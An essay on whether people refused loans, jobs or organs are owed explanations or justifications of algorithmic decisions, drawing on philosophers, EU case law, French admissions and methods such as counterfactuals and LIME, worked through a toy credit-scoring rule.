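# Explaining and Justifying Decisions: Can an Idealised Explanation Be Acceptable to the Person Decided About?

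## The person refused and the two questions they can ask

A person refused a loan or a job may want to know how the decision came about and what makes it right. The answer to the first question is an explanation, and the answer to the second is a justification. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about which of the two a decision-maker owes people and how accurate it has to be.

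Ana has applied for a loan. Her lender works out a score from her income and her debt, both in thousands:

score = income − debt² ÷ 10

The lender approves an application when the score is at least 30. Ana has an income of 35 and a debt of 10, so she scores 35 − 10 = 25, and the lender refuses her. Because the debt is squared, each additional thousand of debt lowers the score by more than the one before. The first thousand lowers it by 0.1, and the eleventh by 2.1.

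Nobody has told Ana any of this. She can't see the real model behind her refusal, and it is too complicated for her to follow even if she could see it. The short rule stands in for that model so that a reader, unlike Ana, can check with pencil and paper whether an explanation of her refusal is true.

### How it happened and what makes it right

Ana would ordinarily ask both questions with the single word "why", which is part of the problem. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that someone who asks "why?" about a rejected credit-card application wants reasons that justify the rejection, not just its causes. Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, makes the same distinction for a denied loan. A lender may refuse because it doesn't expect the loan to be profitable, and it can say so, but it must not refuse because of the applicant's race or gender, or because the loan officer staked the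 application in a poker game and lost. If someone scanned the loan officer's brain during the decision, the scan might correctly identify which region was instrumental in the rejection, but the applicant would still have only a cause, not a reason that could be judged good or bad.

Hadfield concludes that people in Ana's position want the justification, and care about the mechanics only where a rule governs how the decision is made. That exception is a large one, because lenders may not decide by race. Ana can't be sure that her refusal was justified unless somebody has found out enough about how it came about to rule race out. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in Washington, D.C., connected the two questions in a similar way. After the city fired colleagues of hers on the basis of a complex, proprietary model of teacher performance, she asked how anyone could justify using a measure they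 couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from Bax's question and argues that people subject to powerful institutions have a right to explanations.

A good answer to one question can leave the other unanswered. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a simple and transparent algorithm that manages a queue for donated organs. It weighs all the proper factors, then lowers the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. Patients who understand this algorithm will trust it less as a result. Their opposite example is paracetamol, which people have relied on for decades, with good reason, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

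Each question also contains narrower ones. *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) describes Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. She wants a true account of why she was rejected, not just a plausible story. Nora could be asking which of her features caused the rejection, or which merely correlated with it. She could also be asking about the past cases the algorithm learned from, or what its designers set it to optimise (perhaps how long an employee will stay, if staff turnover is expensive). Ana can likewise ask which of her figures counted, or why the threshold is 30.

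When Ana asks what makes the decision right, she may mean her own refusal or the lender's use of this model on everybody. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use the word "justification" only for the model as a whole and treat a challenge to one person's decision as a separate matter. In an interview (Stanford HAI, *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh*, 2020), Vredenburgh said that we sometimes need to ask a more basic question, which is whether anyone should be doing this at all, however clear the method.

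### Ana, the lender and the model

Ana is the decision subject, the person whom the decision is about and who bears its effects. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish decision subjects from "executors", who make decisions, and "operators", who give a system its inputs and receive its outputs. In their loan example, the employee who deals with the applicant mostly passes on a result, under a policy that more senior staff set. The decision-maker is the person or institution that makes a decision or answers for the system that makes it. In Ana's case, that is the lender, not the clerk on the phone or the software.

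A model is opaque when people can't follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model may be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Both are true of the model Ana's lender uses.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. If the lender really used the short rule and published it, Ana could do the sum herself and would need no second model to explain it. Researchers disagree about how often such a model would be good enough. Rudin holds that on structured data with meaningful features, simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors,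 but she reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. Babic and colleagues also favour interpretable models where developers can build them, but they doubt that this is always possible for images, text or large medical records. Rudin's claim is strongest for data like incomes and debts. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) adds that decision-makers control how opaque their systems are, since they choose the algorithm, and that choosing a more explainable one often reduces performance only slightly. If a lender tells Ana that its model is too complex to explain, that is partly the result of the lender's own choice.

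A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the decision. One common approach is to fit a simple model that imitates the opaque one, at least near the case in question, and base the explanation on the simple model. Babic and colleagues illustrate LIME, a leading method, with a refused loan applicant called Steve. LIME builds a linear formula that would also have refused Steve, and his explanation describes how income or debt figures in that formula. Ana might receive the explanation "A thousand of debt counts against you about twice as much as a thousand of income counts for you." This is correct around her own debt of 10 but not far from it. A further thousand of debt takes off about 4 points for an applicant who owes 20, and half a point for one who owes 2.

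### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, also about a loan, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Huang and Grote describe counterfactual explanation as now the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand a decision about them and see what might change the next one. Ana could receive several explanations of this kind.

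| Change | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 10 | 25 | Refused |
| Earn 5 more | 40 | 10 | 30 | Approved |
| Owe 3 less | 35 | 7 | 30.1 | Approved |
| Earn 2 more and owe 2 less | 37 | 8 | 30.6 | Approved |

Each line is exactly true of the lender's rule without revealing it. Wachter and colleagues consider this the great advantage of counterfactuals. The internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interconnected variables, which is extremely hard to convey to a layperson. A counterfactual describes only how the result depends on facts about Ana.

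Wachter and colleagues' ideal is the "closest possible world", the one with the smallest change that would have got Ana the loan. Which change is smallest depends on how we measure it. If we add the changes in income and debt together, the smallest is for Ana to pay off a little under 3 thousand of her debt and leave her income as it is. If we plot income against debt and take the straight-line distance, it is to earn about 1.3 thousand more and owe about 2.1 thousand less. Neither measure reflects whether Ana can get a pay rise. Wachter and colleagues don't commit to a measure and suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which seems sensible, but somebody still has to choose which ones.

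That somebody is normally the lender. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) raises this as an objection to all explanations that single out a few features. These explanations are meant to serve the decision subject's autonomy, yet they leave the decision-maker to judge what is best for her. They also serve businesses' own interests, because a business can keep the rest of its model secret.

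### Why a good answer is hard to give

A woman in Austria, whom the court papers call CK, had an experience similar to Ana's. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that heard her complaint saw clear signs that the firm's information did not match the facts, because that information showed her to have very good credit standing.

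That court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that EU data protection law gives people like CK a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to their data. It also held that a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions that it might help to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual.

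So the explanation has to be both short and true, which Vredenburgh argues is hard. False explanations are useless or worse, because people who act on them change their behaviour and get no nearer to what they want. Only experts and people who can afford to hire them can understand a detailed and accurate explanation, while a simple one may miss the factors that mattered. Vredenburgh raises this as an objection to her own view and thinks she can answer it with high-level descriptions of the rules that a decision-maker follows, but she accepts that these may be only approximately true of the process.

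Rudin says more bluntly that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model perfectly, she reasons, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. This argument applies to explanations meant to imitate the whole model (how closely they do so is called fidelity, and can be measured), but not to a single counterfactual. "With an income of 40 you would have got the loan" is true and doesn't imitate the model. But it tells Ana very little, and if she wants to know how the lender treats debt in general, she must again choose between the full model and something partly false.

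A further difficulty would remain even if the model were simple. Suppose the lender tells Ana that it refused her because she has been in her job for less than a year. That might be a decent reason for caution, but the rule doesn't include time in a job, so it can't be why she was refused. In philosophy, a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, and a motivating reason is one that somebody actually acted on. The lender has given Ana a normative reason as if it were a motivating one. Babic and colleagues think that normative reasons are what matter to her in the end, and that she has a right to a justification but not to an explanation. A justification won't satisfy someone who, like Nora, wants to know what really happened.

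Realistically, then, Ana can often get only an account that its author knows to be false in some respect but offers because Ana can use it. Such an account is idealised, in roughly the sense that scientists' models often are. Whether she could have good reason to accept it is a separate question from whether she would put up with it.

People have some reason to ask these questions mostly about algorithms. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* notes that models fitted to large datasets are harder to follow than the logic human decision-makers use, and the right that CK relied on covers only automated decisions. But Vredenburgh's argument covers bureaucracies as much as software. Her leading example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom officials arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge, and she writes that algorithms "just make the stakes more vivid". Judges publish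 reasons, but Babic and colleagues point out that the true causes of a ruling may be hidden even from the judge who wrote it. Huang and Grote report a worry that by demanding explanations of algorithms, we may hold them to a standard that older institutions have never met. If an experienced loan officer had turned Ana down on a hunch, she could have asked the same two questions, and the officer might have found them just as hard to answer.

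## Explaining a decision and justifying it

A loan officer who turned Ana down on a hunch could still defend the refusal afterwards, perhaps by pointing out that repayments on another loan would leave her too little to live on. That may be a good defence, but it doesn't explain the hunch. Babic and colleagues use this difference between normative and motivating reasons to argue that decision-makers should justify what their algorithms do and worry less about explaining it.

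### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

Normative reasons count in favour of an act, a phrase Babic and colleagues quote from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. They read Derek Parfit as holding that normative reasons are objective and lie outside the agent, while motivating reasons are tied to the agent's state of mind in a way that philosophers dispute. The same consideration can be both kinds of reason. Parfit wrote that when we act for a normative reason, "it becomes our motivating reason". Jonathan Dancy uses "normative" and "motivating" only as reminders of whether he is asking if a reason was good or if it moved somebody.

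Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it with John, who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and tell him if he has the disease. He could have asked his doctor for a test, but he can't be bothered. These reasons completely explain his donation, and his plan even makes sense as a way of finding out. But they don't adequately justify the donation, because he knows that it might put other people at risk and that a test at the doctor's wouldn't.

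In a changed version of the story, John is healthy and the hospital is short of blood, but he donates only to impress somebody in the queue. The donation is now justified, but not by his reason for making it. The organ queue that penalises drivers of red sports cars is like the original version, in which the decision is explained but not justified. The paracetamol case is closer to the changed version.

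People use the word "explanation" for several of these answers. A causal explanation gives the cause of an outcome, which for Ana is that her debt of 10 lowered her score to 25. An intentional explanation gives somebody's aim, which for the lender may have been to avoid loans that people don't repay. A normative explanation gives the reason an outcome was right, which might be that a further loan would have done Ana more harm than good. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, follows Vredenburgh in defining a justification as telling people why an outcome is appropriate, right or good, which makes it a normative explanation.

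Babic and colleagues suspect that we ask for a machine's motives out of habit, because we ask for each other's, and that a machine generally has none that we could find. Any intentions belong to the people who built or bought it. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) argue that an explanation should start from those intentions. We explain a chair's legs by saying that its maker wanted it to be stable, and we can explain an algorithm by saying what its designers wanted it to do, how they went about it and why they chose that method over another. People can follow such an explanation even if they can't follow the model's calculations. It is also closer to a justification, because once we know the designers' aim, we can ask whether it was a good one.

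### Tom's place in the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues propose that a decision is justifiable when there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes expected benefits and harms. They apply this to Tom, who needs a kidney and wants to know why an algorithm has placed him low in the queue. They think a post hoc explanation from a method like LIME would fail him in two ways. It is meant to reveal what drove the algorithm's ranking but doesn't reliably do so, and it isn't a good normative reason either, because a technical approximation doesn't track moral considerations.

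They would instead have people reason about Tom's place in the queue. Some considerations are about consequences: how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. Others apply whatever the consequences, such as the rule that nobody's race, ethnicity or religion should count. They note that the organisation that runs the American transplant network already tries to balance both kinds, and that no automated explanation method does anything similar.

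They then describe a queue of 100 patients. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and 50 are White, in their fifties and in poor health. The algorithm gives the White patients places 1 to 50 and the Black patients places 51 to 100. Tom, who is Black, is in place 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this.

But a rule of treating the sickest first would produce exactly this queue, and Babic and colleagues take that rule seriously in another example, about a flu outbreak. There, the rule leads doctors to refuse Black patients four times as often as White ones, and Babic and colleagues want to know the cause before they judge. The rule still justifies the refusals if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not if the doctors' measurements miss sickness in Black patients. Tom could reply that a kidney would give him more healthy years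 than it would give a man of 60 in poor health. The dispute is then about how to weigh need against benefit, which the phrase "sufficiently acceptable" doesn't settle.

Babic and colleagues also consider defending the queue on the grounds that a coin flip decided everybody's place. One could then argue that the process was neutral and the result fair, however it looks. They suspect that whether the process or the outcome matters more depends on the context. Drawing lots for scarce vaccines might be justifiable in an emergency, but drawing lots for kidneys in ordinary times seems wrong to them.

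But the coin-flip defence is a problem for their claim that Tom has a right to a justification but not to an explanation. There are about 10²⁹ ways to distribute 50 White patients over 100 places, all equally likely if chance orders the queue, and only one puts all 50 in front. Anyone who saw this queue would have overwhelming grounds to disbelieve that a coin had produced it, and Tom would want proof of what had happened. A justification that appeals to a fair process depends on facts about the process, so Tom can't assess it without at least part of an explanation.

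Babic and colleagues call for justifications only for some decisions. Nobody needs one for each trade an algorithm makes on a financial market, but a patient refused scarce medical care has a strong claim to one. For the cases in between, they suggest letting people apply for a justification, much as they might appeal a decision. They want humans to write these justifications because they doubt that a machine trained on facts, including facts about what most people prefer, could work out which moral principle should come first. A decision-maker could write a false justification, but Babic and colleagues argue that requiring one still gives other people something to challenge.

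### Reasons that the person could accept

Babic and colleagues describe what makes a decision justifiable but say less about how to present the justification to Tom. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, start from the person who receives it. For them, an explanation describes how a decision was actually made, and it succeeds if the person understands it. A justification offers reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to that person. Here they draw on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who judged an argument by whether its audience agrees with it. In their loan example, the explanation is that the applicant's income is below a threshold. The justification adds that the threshold protects borrowers from debts they can't repay, that the lender set it using statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that people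 just below it can get a different product or a further review.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of how people act and argue helps distinguish four models that explanations and justifications can follow. These models have been used to analyse how French universities reject applicants.

| Model | The explanation gives | The justification appeals to | In French admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
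| Technical | How the algorithm works | Its scientific soundness | Applicants got help with the system when they wanted advice on which courses to choose |
| Norm-oriented | The norms that the designers really followed | Norms that the system complies with, whether or not the designers had them in mind | Officials pointed to the law, and applicants believed that good marks should earn a place |
| Expressive | The designers' real motives and values | Values that the applicant shares | Applicants got standard replies, and families complained of dehumanisation |
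| Communicative | Arguments, exchanged until the applicant understands | Arguments, exchanged until the applicant finds the decision legitimate | Applicants rarely had a chance to discuss the decision |

School leavers in France apply through a national platform, Parcoursup, which has used a well-known matching algorithm since 2018 to pair applicants with courses. Universities set their own criteria, and some select by hand while others use local algorithms. Regional authorities receive about 23,000 appeals a year. Course staff may get 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons within a short period, and they often answer with standard text. Tajouri and colleagues conclude that attempts to justify refusals mostly fail, and that the usual mistake is to appeal to the norms that shaped the system when addressing people who care about different ones.

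Some of the reasons given were untrue. Regulations forbid universities to select master's students by their grades, but the director of one law programme admitted that the programme did so in practice. The reason recorded on the platform for master's courses would then be that a rejected applicant was at a "satisfactory level", while those admitted were "excellent".

Tajouri and colleagues analyse a case and did not run an experiment. They rely on existing surveys and a book about people who contested their results, so their evidence comes mostly from people who were disappointed. In one of the surveys they cite, only 27% of students called the platform unfair. They consider real dialogue the most promising remedy, but they acknowledge that French admissions have hardly tried it and that universities don't have enough staff for it.

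If a justification aims at agreement, a dishonest one may work better than an honest one. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this danger with an imagined company that filters out job applicants who live outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says it hires locally to support the community. Many people would find that reason acceptable, although the company's motive may be to keep out poorer applicants or ethnic minorities. Agreement therefore can't be enough, and somebody also has to check the stated reason against what the company does.

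Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, make the same point in general terms. A justification without an explanation behind it can be tuned to please its reader while the system discriminates, so they want people to receive both. They propose four principles for writing justifications:

- **Normative:** it sets out the norms, values and intentions behind the system, where an explanation would describe the mechanism.
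- **Argumentative:** it presents the points of view of the different parties, so that readers can weigh them.
- **Challengeable:** it invites the reader to object and doesn't claim to be the last word.
- **Relational:** it fits the relation between the institution and the person it addresses.

Their example is a system that the Austrian employment service AMS planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability, so that counsellors could decide what support to offer. Its deployment stopped in 2020. Kolářová and Schmude drafted two information sheets for the people it would have rated. One gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong classification could harm them. The other lists the ethical principles that, according to the institution, guided the system's development. Kolářová and Schmude suggest that a further sheet could report whether the system follows these principles in practice.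 That sheet seems essential, because the company with the address filter would also willingly publish a list of its own principles. The sheets are illustrations, and Kolářová and Schmude leave it to future studies to find out how jobseekers would respond to them.

### One refusal, the rule or the whole system

Ana may want the lender to justify other things besides her own refusal and the model as a whole. Pamuk lists five aspects of a decision that somebody could justify, and in Ana's case they lead to quite different questions.

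| What somebody could justify | What Ana might ask |
|---|---|
| The decision in one case | Why was it right to refuse me? |
| The decision rule | Why square the debt, and why set the bar at 30? |
| The measure that the system optimises | Why predict missed payments, and not how much good a loan would do? |
| The training and how well it worked | Whose past loans did the model learn from, and how often is it wrong? |
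| The effects on society | Which groups find it harder to borrow now? |

A counterfactual helps with none of them. Loi and colleagues object that it assumes the lender is right to judge people by income and debt, and treats Ana as interested only in her own result. It can also mislead her about fairness. If a model discriminates through postcodes, race won't appear in the explanation. In another model, a change of race might alter the result because the designers used race to make the predictions fairer, and the explanation would then look like proof of discrimination.

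In its place they propose "design publicity", which requires the decision-maker to publish four things. Value transparency covers the system's goals and why they are worth pursuing. Translation transparency covers how the designers turned those goals into something a computer can measure. Performance transparency covers how well the system achieves the goals and how its makers tested this. Consistency transparency is proof that the same algorithm decides every case.

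They work through an example in which a stadium's owners consider using face recognition at the gates to keep terrorists out. The owners' goals are security, fairness and little disruption. In the imagined translation of these goals into a system, the vendor treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, so it trains the system to be right as often as possible. It takes fairness to mean equal error rates across racial and gender groups. To show how well the system performs, it publishes those error rates, describes its test data and discloses where the system works less well, such as in bad light.

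Security experts could object that missing a terrorist is far worse than stopping a fan, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose there are 50,000 visitors and one is a terrorist. A system that lets everybody in is right 99.998% of the time. It also passes the fairness test, because it stops no innocent person and would miss every terrorist, whatever group they belong to. Anyone who reads the vendor's translation of the goals can find this problem, but an explanation of why the gate stopped one particular fan would not reveal it.

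Design publicity doesn't prevent mistakes in single cases. A lender that predicts repayment will refuse some people who would have repaid, and Ana may be one of them. Loi and colleagues argue that her refusal can still be justified. They borrow John Rawls's idea that people's shares are just if they result from just institutions, and they treat the algorithm as an institution. If it pursues justifiable goals to a justifiable degree, and the lender applies it to everyone alike, then all of its decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. A lender that retrains its model should announce the change and show that the new version is considerably better, since otherwise people with identical finances could get different answers in different months for no good reason.

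Ana might accept all this and still ask for an exception. Loi and colleagues compare an exception for one person to a hospital that allots a scarce treatment by lottery but gives it to the head physician's son. And if the lender made the exception for everyone who wanted it, the rule would no longer serve its purpose. This is a good answer if Ana can say only that she wants the loan. It is weaker if she has signed a contract for a better-paid job, which is not a factor in the rule, because the lender could make an exception for everybody with such a contract and still avoid bad loans. In an imaginary dialogue by Tajouri and colleagues, a lender refuses nearly the same plea from an applicant with a new permanent job, saying it must hold everybody to one standard, but a rule improved to take such jobs into account would also hold everybody to one standard.

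### Why Pamuk wants to justify the system

Pamuk writes about governments, and she would focus on what the system optimises, how its makers trained it and what it does to society. She would do so partly because she thinks the usual explanations leave people dependent on somebody else, though their defenders recommend them as empowering.

She accepts that a correct counterfactual gives people more power to get what they want, but it contains too little information for them to examine it. They have to take it on authority when deciding whether to act on it, and whoever selects it gains power over how they live. If the state picks the change it considers best for them, it is paternalistic. If it picks the smallest change on some technical measure, it may not have considered their interests at all. They can't tell which of these has happened.

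Pamuk asks us to imagine child-protection software that lists what parents must do to keep their child, such as being punctual for appointments, giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents are formally free to ignore this advice, but few would dare to, even if it made no sense to them. Since poor families are over-represented in these systems, she regards such advice as a form of social control.

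A social worker could make the same demands. Pamuk replies that parents can argue their case with a social worker, and that a person's demands are more likely to make intuitive sense. She adds that people who follow an algorithm's advice make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. Her first two points are about how officials use the software, and an office could partly answer them by letting parents discuss the advice with somebody who has the authority to change it.

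She objects that technical transparency provides both too much information and too little. The public gets parameters, inputs and calculations that don't correspond to anything in ordinary life, and would need further explanations to interpret them. People then depend on experts to select and translate the information. Government officials often don't understand these systems either, so they hire outside experts, who frequently come from the companies that built the tools.

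The Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows that this can happen even with good intentions. The tool scores the risk to children reported to a Pennsylvania county's child welfare office. The county published much of its data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the staff at work. The experts who studied this material disagreed. An evaluation commissioned by the county found no significant racial bias, while other researchers held that the scores were biased and that staff had reduced the effect by distrusting them. The debate stayed largely among academics. According to Pamuk, county officials never explained in a public forum their aims or the trade-offs they had made.

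Pamuk wants officials to give a system-level justification, in which the people who run the system defend the choices behind it, and its effects on different groups, in terms the public can understand. She applies this to the American "Catch and Revoke" policy of March 2025, under which the State Department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups. The press reported 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half, and the students received no evidence. A counterfactual explanation might tell a student which phrases to delete, but it would frighten others into silence without showing whether the policy was right. A list of heavily weighted phrases would raise suspicions that only experts could follow up. Pamuk would ask how the developers defined "terrorist" and "antisemitic", whose posts they trained the tool on, whether it treats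 nationalities differently, and how many wrongly revoked visas the government will accept to catch one real sympathiser.

As evidence that such justifications work, Pamuk cites the United Kingdom in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the government cancelled school-leaving exams and used an algorithm to assign grades. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, and it set out how this had affected different kinds of school. People could then trace the damage to specific choices by individual officials. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned, even though, as she stresses, the algorithm had broken no law.

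Pamuk's example is less conclusive than she suggests. Hundreds of thousands of families were comparing expected grades with actual ones on the same day, and many would have been angry even without an official account. As Pamuk acknowledges, the algorithm also involved no machine learning, so its designers had chosen its rules and could say why. She uses Allegheny, where the model did learn from data, as an example of officials giving no such justification, so it can't show what one would have achieved. She also says that success depends on a critical public and on ways of penalising officials.

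### When people disagree about the standards

Any justification relies on a standard, and people disagree about standards. Some think kidneys should go to the sickest patients, and others think they should go to the patients who will live longest with them. Researchers have defined fairness in several ways, and a system often can't satisfy all of them at once. If Tom rejects the standard used, it may seem that nobody has justified the decision to him.

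Loi and colleagues reply that a justification doesn't have to persuade everyone or be final. In the stadium example, experts can attack the weighing of errors, the definition of fairness and the database of faces. Loi and colleagues count this as a success because the owners have declared what they think matters and the public can make them revise it. The reply is modest, since it shows how a disagreement can become public but not how anybody should resolve it.

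Pamuk goes further and leaves the decision to politics. She rejects the tradition in political philosophy that looks for reasons nobody could reasonably reject, because it gives citizens no role except to receive those reasons. In her view, officials may offer partisan reasons as long as they have to defend them in hearings, in the press and before legislatures. She compares a new algorithm to a new budget or a change in welfare benefits, which a government has to defend even if it is legal. Because officials act in citizens' name, citizens may set the standard as well as apply it.

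That account fits two of the cases badly. The students in the visa case are foreign nationals who can't vote in the United States, so officials could satisfy their principals completely while treating the students badly. Ana's lender is a private company and doesn't act in her name. Babic and colleagues' answer would cover both cases, because they deny that agreement makes a decision right. They point out that slavery is wrong even if a whole population approves of it. They would instead adjust public intuitions and moral principles to one another until the two fit together, a method known as reflective equilibrium. But philosophers who use this method also reach different conclusions, and a lender has to choose a threshold in the meantime. Politics or the law should probably set the standard where it can, as the law already does for race, and where it can't, the decision-maker should have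 to state its choice openly.

### If we already know what should count

In 2019 the philosopher Scott Robbins raised a different problem, which Babic and colleagues quote and answer. They agree with him that we should demand an explanation of the decision, not of whoever or whatever made it. But Robbins argued that to check whether a decision rests on acceptable considerations, we must already know which considerations are acceptable. If we know that, he argued, we don't need machine learning, because we could write the rule ourselves.

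Babic and colleagues reply that we can know which factors should count without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might agree that only college grades and admission test scores matter, yet not know which combination of the two picks out the most talented students. Similarly, Ana's lender might be certain that income and debt are fair to consider, but need thousands of past loans to discover that the harm done by debt grows with its square.

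This does show that machine learning can be useful to people who know what should count. Somebody still has to decide what "talented" means before machine learning can find the best combination, so learned weights need a justification too. The reply also does little to justify opaque models, because a formula with two inputs is short enough to print on the application form, however the weights were found. If the acceptable considerations are few and known, an interpretable model can often use them, and the lender loses its best excuse for using a model that nobody can follow.

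Robbins's objection still largely applies where opaque models are most useful, which is in finding patterns across large numbers of inputs that nobody has examined one by one. Pamuk gives the example of a child-protection system that rates a child as high-risk because of the parent's postcode, shopping habits or employment history. Some legal scholars would no longer require such connections to make intuitive sense. Pamuk would keep that requirement for the system as a whole, and ask officials to defend its purpose and its effects on different groups. That may be the most anyone can do with a model of this kind, but figures for the whole county would not explain why a particular mother's shopping should count against her.

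## What it takes to be understandable, faithful and checkable

A mother who hears that her shopping counted against her may want to understand that explanation, know that it is true, and have somebody outside the county check it. Computer scientists often call all of this "interpretability", but an explanation can be understandable, faithful (true of the process that produced the decision) or verifiable (open to a check by someone other than the explainer) without being either of the other two.

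Ana can understand the explanation that the lender refused her because she had been in her job only a short time, but it is false, and she has no way to find that out. The lender might instead send her every number in its real model. That would be faithful, but she couldn't follow it, and nobody outside the lender could tell whether it had used those numbers. Or the lender might mistakenly file last year's version of its model with a regulator. Ana couldn't follow the file, and it would misdescribe how she was refused, but the regulator could discover the error by running old applications through the model.

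Whether an explanation is understandable depends on who receives it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that a specialist may be able to read a small network of probabilities, while a layperson may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. But nobody can follow even a simple weighted sum if thousands of features matter.

An explanation can match a model's results and still be wrong about how the model reached them. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-arrest. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores and, because that model depended on race, claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that uses race can closely match the scores of one that doesn't. Fidelity measures only how well the results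 match, so it can't show whether COMPAS itself uses race.

### The rule, the code and the run

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) separates three things a person might know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, which for Ana's lender means the formula for the score and the threshold of 30. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, such as which part adds up an applicant's debts and where it sends the total. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

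People can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists knew which function two standard software packages were meant to compute, but they found coding errors only when they compared the results. Someone can trace every number through the layers of a small neural network and still not know what rule it has learned. When cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, they corrupt the data even if the algorithm and the code are both perfect.

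Creel writes about the problems of skilled people who build and use such systems. She sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise, which are Ana's two main problems. Functional transparency would still help Ana if the lender put it in plain words, because she could see whether the rule uses anything it shouldn't. Structural transparency would help her only through an expert. Run transparency includes the input data, which Ana can check better than anybody. If a clerk typed a debt of 10 when she owes 1, she should have scored 34.9 and got the loan.

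Such mistakes are common in long forms. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of the entries, over half of the forms will contain at least one error. If the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain one, compared with 2% for a rule that uses only income and debt. A person who can see her own entries can catch such an error without understanding the model.

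### A simple model fitted near one person

If the lender can't state its real rule in plain words, it can fit a simple model, called a local surrogate, that approximates the real one for cases close to Ana's. Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME, which can do this for any model because it needs only the model's answers. Here f is the opaque model and g is the simple one. For Ana, the method would work as follows.

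1. The program makes up applicants by randomly changing the details of Ana's application.
2. It runs each of them through f and records the score.
3. It gives each made-up applicant a weight that shrinks with distance from Ana. A common formula is exp(−distance² ÷ σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls. If σ is 3 thousand, somebody 3 thousand away from Ana counts 0.37 times as much as somebody identical to her, and somebody 6 thousand away counts about 0.02 times as much.
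4. It chooses the g that makes the following total as small as possible:

sum of [weight × (f's score − g's score)²] + penalty for the complexity of g

The first part of the total increases when g's output differs from f's, especially for cases close to Ana. The second keeps g short enough to read. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of features g could use. If the real model used 200 facts about Ana and the limit were five, the other 195 would be left out of her explanation, however much they mattered together.

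The short rule can play the part of f to show how the fitting works. Two made-up applicants have Ana's income of 35 and owe 8 and 12, so they really score 28.6 and 20.6. A line through Ana's score that takes off 2 points per thousand of debt gives them 29 and 21, an error of 0.4 each time. A line that takes off only 1 point gives them 27 and 23, which is wrong by 1.6 and 2.4, so the method prefers the first. With samples close to Ana and evenly spread around her, it arrives at almost exactly this surrogate:

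surrogate score = 25 + (income − 35) − 2 × (debt − 10)

A different neighbourhood would have produced a different explanation of the same refusal. If the samples had all owed between 10 and 20, the best-fitting line would have subtracted about 3 points per thousand. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to random variation in the samples, because distant samples get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists random sampling among several sources of uncertainty in the method that people shouldn't overlook.

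Creel concludes that LIME provides partial functional transparency, because it shows roughly which features mattered to one decision. It provides no structural or run transparency, and the original system never builds the linear model that the explanation describes.

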